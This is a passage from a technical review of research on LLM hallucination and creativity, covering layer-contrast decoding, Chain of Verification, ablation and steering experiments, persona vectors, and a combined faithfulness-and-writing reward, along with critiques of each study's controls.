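where $q_N$ and $q_M$ are the probabilities from the two layers, and applies softmax to the scores. It excludes any token whose probability in the last layer is less than a tenth of the highest one, so that very unlikely tokens can't win through a large ratio.

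Suppose the last layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.5 and Olympia 0.4, and the early layer gives them 0.5 and 0.05. The ratios of last-layer to early-layer probability are 1 and 8. If no other token passes the cut-off, Olympia's final probability is 8/9, or about 89%.

Chuang and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows results for the original LLaMA models before and after the change. The grader counted "I have no comment" as true but not informative.

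| Model | True and informative | True | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 26.9% → 40.8% | 30.4% → 42.1% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| 13 billion | 32.4% → 44.6% | 38.8% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| 33 billion | 31.7% → 49.1% | 62.5% → 56.4% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| 65 billion | 34.8% → 49.2% | 50.2% → 54.3% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

With layer contrast, all four models gave more answers that were both true and informative, but they abstained less. The 33-billion-parameter model had abstained most, and its share of untrue answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. When asked about the effects of red shoes, it had originally replied "I have no comment", but with layer contrast it claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide.

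The method brings out facts that the model has learned, so it has nothing to bring out for the footbridge. It may also make a guess look more certain. Suppose the last layer gives ten names a probability of 0.1 each, and the early layer gives one of them 0.02 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. The contrast raises that name from 10% to about 38%, only because the early layer gave it a lower probability than the others.

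### Chain of Verification

A model can also check its own draft. In *Chain of Verification*, from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the model goes through four steps:

1. It drafts a response.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

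The better versions hide the draft from the model while it answers the questions, because a model that can see the draft tends to repeat its own errors. Strictly, this method is a series of prompts rather than a way of picking tokens, but it also leaves the weights unchanged.

Checking a model's answer with separate questions works because models often answer a narrow question better than a broad one. When asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton, but when asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. On similar list questions, about 17% of the names LLaMA 65B gave were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

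On these lists, verification cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question and correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the share of claims that were true rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that false claims fell from 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and true ones from 9.3 to 8.8, so most of the removed claims were false.

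The improvement depends on the model having learned the facts it is checking. For very rare facts, a system that retrieved documents still did better. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, the method may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields. When a model has made up the lighthouse keeper's birthplace, asking it separately where she was born can expose the guess only if it answers differently the second time.

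### Effects on creativity

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) measured how Chain of Verification, layer contrast and document retrieval affect performance on creative tasks. They tested Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B, running each experiment three times and sampling at temperature 1.

The first task, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions. The task imposes up to five constraints that forbid particular programming techniques. The convergent score is the share of programs that pass all the tests and obey the constraints. The divergent score is the average share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the human solutions.

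In the second task, CS4, the model revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. The convergent score multiplies coherence by the share of constraints satisfied. The divergent score measures how rarely the story repeats sequences of two to four words. Banerjee and colleagues ran CS4 only on the two smaller Llama models and Mistral.

The methods hardly affected convergent creativity. The table gives the approximate change in divergent creativity as a percentage of the score without the method.

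| Method | Programming (NeoCoder) | Stories (CS4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder, −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for both Llama models, +2% for Mistral |
| Layer contrast | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | −8% for Llama 1B, −3% to −2% for the others |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues had expected all three methods to reduce creativity, but Chain of Verification increased it. They suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to explore alternatives. Any second attempt might also increase creativity, and testing this would require a control in which the model revises its draft without the questions. They acknowledge that they didn't isolate the cause.

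The near-zero result for retrieval is weak evidence about retrieval in general. The programming problems are presented as short stories, while the retrieved documents were mostly tutorials and technical documentation, so the documents often lacked the ideas needed to solve the problems.

The divergent scores are also fairly crude. The NeoCoder score doesn't require the program to work, so a broken program with many unusual techniques can score well. The CS4 score can't detect an unoriginal plot if the wording is new.

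Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy in any of these runs. The earlier studies found that Chain of Verification and layer contrast reduced errors, but in other models and on other tasks. We therefore don't know whether the 1-billion-parameter Llama model that became 12.5% more divergent also fabricated less, or whether the loss with layer contrast came with any gain in accuracy. The results do show that not every method designed to reduce hallucination also reduces creativity. Answering the question in the paper's title would require scoring the same model with the same settings on both factual questions and creative tasks.

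Banerjee and colleagues suspected that layer contrast reduces variety because it subtracts early layers that support creativity. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a program would be divergently creative, and the classifiers did best when they used the early layers. But layer contrast also excludes every token below its cut-off, while the ordinary runs sampled from the full distribution. The cut-off alone could make text less varied, and they don't report testing this.

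In a follow-up, they kept the cut-off and added new terms to the score for each token:

$$\log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}+0.5\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\log q_a(x)-0.5\sum_{b\in\mathcal B}\log q_b(x)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of five layers that best predicted creativity, and $\mathcal B$ is the set of five that predicted it worst. Using these sets raised divergent creativity in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent creativity. Since the cut-off stayed the same, the choice of layers seems to matter. The classifiers had to be trained on the model's own programs, because those trained on Llama's didn't help Qwen-Coder.

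The follow-up compared the new method with ordinary layer contrast on NeoCoder, so some of the gain may only have restored what layer contrast had removed. The five amplified layers have a total weight of 2.5, while the one early layer that the original method subtracts has a weight of 1. If the amplified layers are mostly early ones, the new score largely reverses the contrast meant to bring out facts. This could bring back factual errors along with the variety, and the follow-up didn't test for those errors either.

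## Tests of whether invention and fabrication share a mechanism

Glazer and colleagues tested whether creativity and hallucination share a mechanism by changing the internal activity of two small fine-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, while keeping the decoding method fixed. They looked for the parts of each model that creative writing depends on, suppressed them, and checked whether the model then answered factual questions correctly more often.

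### Removing what creative writing needs

*Mean ablation* takes the vector $a_c(x)$ that a component $c$, such as an attention head, adds to the model's activity for input $x$, and replaces it with that component's average over some reference text $\mathcal D$:

$$a_c(x)\leftarrow\bar a_c=\mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\,[a_c(x')]$$

An ablated component still adds a typical amount, but its output no longer depends on the prompt. Ablating whole MLPs did too much damage, so Glazer and colleagues split each one into quarters and treated every quarter as a component.

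They ablated each component in turn and ranked the components by how far two story-writing scores fell. In the first task, the model writes up to five sentences around three given words, and its "surprise" score is the average distance in meaning between consecutive sentences. The second task is CS4, the story revision task that Banerjee and colleagues also used, with GPT-4 as the judge. The ten components with the best average rank formed each model's "creativity-critical" set.

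Next, they ablated these ten components one at a time while the model answered 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 real search queries from Natural Questions. As a control, they ablated 200 random components. Ablating several of the ten raised accuracy well beyond the range of the control. A component unrelated to accuracy would have about a 1 in 200 chance of beating all the random ones, so several such results among ten are unlikely to be luck. The answers also stayed about the same length.

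Random components are a lenient control, though. Many probably have little effect on anything, while Glazer and colleagues chose the creativity-critical components for their large effect on stories. Those components might also greatly raise or lower trivia accuracy. The reported gains cover only the components that beat the control, apparently four in Llama and five in Qwen. If the other creativity-critical components lowered accuracy by similar amounts, the full sets would show no trade-off. A stricter control would use components that matter just as much for plain writing, such as summaries.

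### Steering towards creative stories

Glazer and colleagues also steered the models. They had each model write stories from 50 sets of three words, with two prompts for each set. The creative prompt asked for unconventional use of the words and ruled out the obvious plot, so a story from "petrol, diesel, pump" couldn't be about filling up a car. The plain prompt asked for a straightforward story. If $\bar h$ is the model's activity at one layer, averaged over a story's tokens, the creativity direction is

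$$v=\mathbb E_{\text{creative}}[\bar h]-\mathbb E_{\text{plain}}[\bar h]$$

and steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activity at every generated token. The table shows the share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly and the surprise score for stories.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Llama, correct | Llama, surprise | Qwen, correct | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
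| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Adding the direction generally made stories more surprising and answers less accurate, and subtracting it did the reverse. But often one changed without the other. At $\alpha=+1$, Qwen's accuracy fell by 7.5 points, but its stories became no more surprising. At $\alpha=-1.5$, Llama's surprise score fell to 0.036 while its accuracy stayed at 50.2%.

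Adding almost any large vector could damage recall, so the losses at positive strengths would be more informative if they were compared with the effect of adding a random vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) includes controls of this kind for other directions. The improvement in accuracy from subtracting the direction is the stronger part of the result, because general damage wouldn't explain it.

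Glazer and colleagues then computed a hallucination direction from 500 TriviaQA questions by subtracting the average activity for correct answers from the average for wrong ones. The cosine similarity between this direction and the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular ones and −1 opposite ones.

For comparison, Glazer and colleagues computed a direction for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews. Its similarity to the creativity direction was −0.07 in Llama but −0.46 in Qwen. They describe these controls as near zero or negative, and conclude that the alignment is specific to creativity and hallucination. But −0.46 is a substantial overlap, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Directions for seemingly unrelated properties can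 evidently overlap, so part of the 0.74 similarity might come from a shared property such as unusual wording.

### Divergent-thinking tests

The directions also affected two tests that don't involve stories. The Alternative Uses Test involves listing unusual uses for everyday objects, and the Divergent Association Task involves naming words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. Higher scores are better. The factuality direction here points towards correct answers.

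| Direction and test | Llama: subtracted, unchanged, added | Qwen: subtracted, unchanged, added |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity, alternative uses | 16.2, 19.3, 28.6 | 9.8, 10.1, 10.5 |
| Creativity, unrelated words | 70.6, 74.7, 74.4 | 65.5, 68.1, 73.7 |
| Factuality, alternative uses | 22.4, 19.3, 18.3 | 11.0, 10.1, 10.0 |
| Factuality, unrelated words | 74.5, 74.7, 74.2 | 70.6, 68.1, 60.7 |

Adding the factuality direction lowered all four scores, though sometimes only slightly, and subtracting the creativity direction did too. This is good evidence that the directions affect more than storytelling. The result on the word task also hints at what they contain. A list of unrelated words contains no claims, so a model can't do well on that task by making up facts. It does well by avoiding the words that would normally come next. A push away from the expected word would help there and hurt on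 trivia, where the expected word is often the right answer.

### Which errors the ablations corrected

Glazer and colleagues count any wrong short answer as a hallucination. They didn't measure how familiar the questions were, and many of the corrected answers in their appendix concern well-known facts. Qwen said that Ralph Fiennes played Oskar Schindler in *Schindler's List*, but after an ablation it gave the right character, Amon Göth. It also said that Italy, which won the 2006 football World Cup, had hosted it, and ablating any one of three components corrected the answer to Germany.

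An ablation can't add a fact to a model, so the model must already have had some information pointing to Germany. Three separate changes each corrected the answer, which suggests that Italy and Germany were nearly tied. Some other errors were hardly fabrications. When asked for the decade in which the New Model Army was created, Qwen answered 1645, which is the right year but isn't a decade.

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors a model makes because it lacks the knowledge from those it makes despite having it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) turn a similar distinction into a test. They rephrase each question, vary the instructions and change the decoding settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If none does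 and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a "confabulation". When they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, the methods for reducing it worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

The World Cup error looks like a semantic illusion, while a made-up birthplace for an obscure lighthouse keeper would be a confabulation. Running Kim and colleagues' test before the ablations would show which kind of error accounts for the gain. About ten rephrasings of each question are enough for fairly stable labels.

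Glazer and colleagues' scoring could also miss a reduction in fabrication. They prompt the models for a single word or phrase and count "I don't know" as wrong. If an ablation made a model stop guessing about obscure people, its accuracy wouldn't rise. Their experiment therefore measures how well the models recall facts, and is only indirect evidence about what the models do when they have no fact to recall.

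### A structural trade-off or a mode of response

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between reducing hallucination and preserving creativity comes from how these models work rather than from prompting or decoding. If they are right, creative writing and false answers depend on some of the same internal computations, so suppressing those computations to reduce hallucination will also reduce creativity somewhat.

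The steering results also fit a context-switching reading. The creativity direction may represent a mode of response, roughly "avoid the obvious", that is useful in a story about petrol but harmful in a quiz. A model could have this mode and still turn it off whenever a prompt asks for a fact. Steering can't distinguish between the two readings because it applies the direction to every prompt, whatever the user wants.

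Ablation gives the structural reading better support. Removing the creativity-critical components from otherwise unmodified models raised their accuracy on factual questions, so those models don't fully turn off the creative mode on their own, though they might be able to learn to. Glazer and colleagues suggest separating the two modes through routing, prompt framing, or different training objectives. A developer could build a crude router from their method by subtracting the creativity direction for factual questions and leaving it alone for stories.

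(*Over-compliance*, a tendency to go along with a request when the model should refuse or question it, is another possible shared factor. *H-Neurons* (2025) links it to a small set of neurons whose activity predicts hallucination. But turning such neurons off changed hallucination rates by only 0.2 percentage points in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), which tested three models including Llama 3.1 8B. Less compliance also wouldn't explain Glazer and colleagues' gains, because refusing to answer earned no credit.)

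### Evidence from changing weights

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (*CreativityNeuro*, 2026) found further evidence for the structural reading by changing weights instead of activity. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, separately for creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and plain ones such as "Be precise". They then enlarged the weights that ranked highly only for the creative prompts. Across six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this improved scores on the unrelated-words task, and human raters generally found the models' alternative uses for objects more original and surprising.

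It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, by an average of 3.1 points. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out weights that ranked highly for MMLU questions. That halved the number of enlarged weights, but accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They conclude that the models' weights don't separate divergent thinking from factual reasoning, but acknowledge that this could be an artifact of how they score weights.

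The failed attempt to protect MMLU scores is the most interesting part, because it should have worked if separate weights handled separate tasks. However, the enlarged weights affect every prompt, so the experiment shows only that a permanent push towards surprising text lowers exam scores. It leaves open whether a model could apply that push only when someone asks for a story.

### Personas and role-play

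A prompt can make a model fabricate. In 2025, Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To find the hallucination vector, researchers record the model's activity under system prompts that tell it to make things up, and subtract its activity under prompts that tell it not to. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting such a vector while the model writes can suppress the trait.

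In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed these vectors in the two models that Glazer and colleagues studied. Three attention heads in a single layer of each model contributed strongly to all six traits tested, including hallucination and humour. Izawa and colleagues argue that these heads mainly control style and have little effect on factual content.

This fits the idea of a mode that a model adopts from context, although steering for hallucination changed MMLU scores more than steering for the other five traits, which changed them by at most 0.5%. None of the three heads in either model is among the components that Glazer and colleagues list with corrected answers, so fabrication on instruction may work differently from the errors their ablations corrected. It may also work differently from a sincere answer about an unfamiliar person.

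Fiction doesn't necessarily disturb a model's internal signal of what is true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The classifier's results hardly changed after they gave the model a story, clearly framed as science fiction, about a civilisation inside the sun. After they gave it a role-play conversation in which the model praised the power of chakras and called itself a god, the classifier labelled true answers on that topic false and false answers true, but its labels for answers to general science questions mostly did not reverse.

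*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that role-play had a smaller effect. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, such as a Darwin who accepts that light travels through an invisible aether. The model adopted the roles convincingly, but its internal representation of the figures' false beliefs moved only about 5% of the way from false to true. The two studies differ on how much role-play changes a model's internal representations, perhaps because they used different models and conversations. Both found cases in which a model's context included falsehoods but its internal signal of truth stayed largely intact, as the context-switching reading requires.

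Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a direction that Glazer and colleagues measured in short stories may behave differently elsewhere. Context changed the signal most in the 27-billion-parameter model and very little in a 4-billion-parameter model. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may therefore be worse at switching between modes than larger ones.

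### Training for both goals

If a model can learn to switch, training should be able to reduce fabrication without making its stories worse. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, tried this with a reward that depends on two judgments. A reward model looks for passages in a response $y$ that the supplied text doesn't support. If $\hat S$ is the set of passages it finds, the reward is

$$R=R_{\text{faithful}}+\mathbb I[\hat S=\varnothing]\,R_{\text{writing}}$$

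Here $R_{\text{faithful}}$ is 1 if $\hat S$ is empty, and otherwise a penalty equal to the unsupported share of the response. The indicator $\mathbb I$ is 1 if $\hat S$ is empty and 0 otherwise, so a response with unsupported content gets no reward for good writing. Training began with 95% creative-writing prompts and gradually shifted to 95% factual tasks. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Summaries with unsupported content | Answers with unsupported content | Creative-writing score |
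|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0% |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4% |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5% |

Training for faithfulness alone made the creative writing worse, and training for writing alone more than tripled the share of faulty summaries. Although these results suggest a structural trade-off, the writing reward slightly reduced unsupported answers to questions, which would be unexpected if invention and fabrication were generally linked. The reward also made summaries steadily longer, and longer summaries have more chances to include an unsupported statement.

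HARPO improved both goals compared with the released model, as did simply averaging the two rewards. Both goals improved in all five models that Yu and colleagues trained with HARPO. So improving one goal doesn't have to worsen the other, at least from where these models started. The writing score was still well below the 43.4% from training on writing alone, though that model didn't have to split its training between two goals.

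Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The reward model that guided training also judged the final summaries and answers, which may exaggerate the improvement. The tests measure faithfulness to a document the model can read, and a model could learn this without learning to answer "I don't know" when asked about a person who isn't in its training data.

### An experiment that could decide between the readings

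A better experiment would use names that researchers have checked against an open training corpus, such as OLMo 2's. For each name, they would ask the model a factual question, giving credit for abstaining, and separately ask it for a story. They would suppress the creativity-critical components only for the factual questions. If fabrication didn't fall, those components would not be driving it on unfamiliar inputs, and both readings would lose much of their support. If it fell, context would be enough to separate the two modes across different requests.

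Such a result wouldn't rule out shared computations, because a router can turn the same component on for one prompt and off for another. Ruling them out requires a test in which the model has to invent fiction and report facts in the same response. For example, a novelist might ask for a scene about an imaginary lighthouse keeper on a real island, with an accurate account of the island's history. Researchers could train or steer models to invent better plots and then check the historical claims. If the structural reading is right, more inventive scenes will contain more false history, even when the prompt clearly marks which parts must be true. If the plots improved and the history stayed accurate or the model flagged gaps in it, that would be strong evidence for context-switching.
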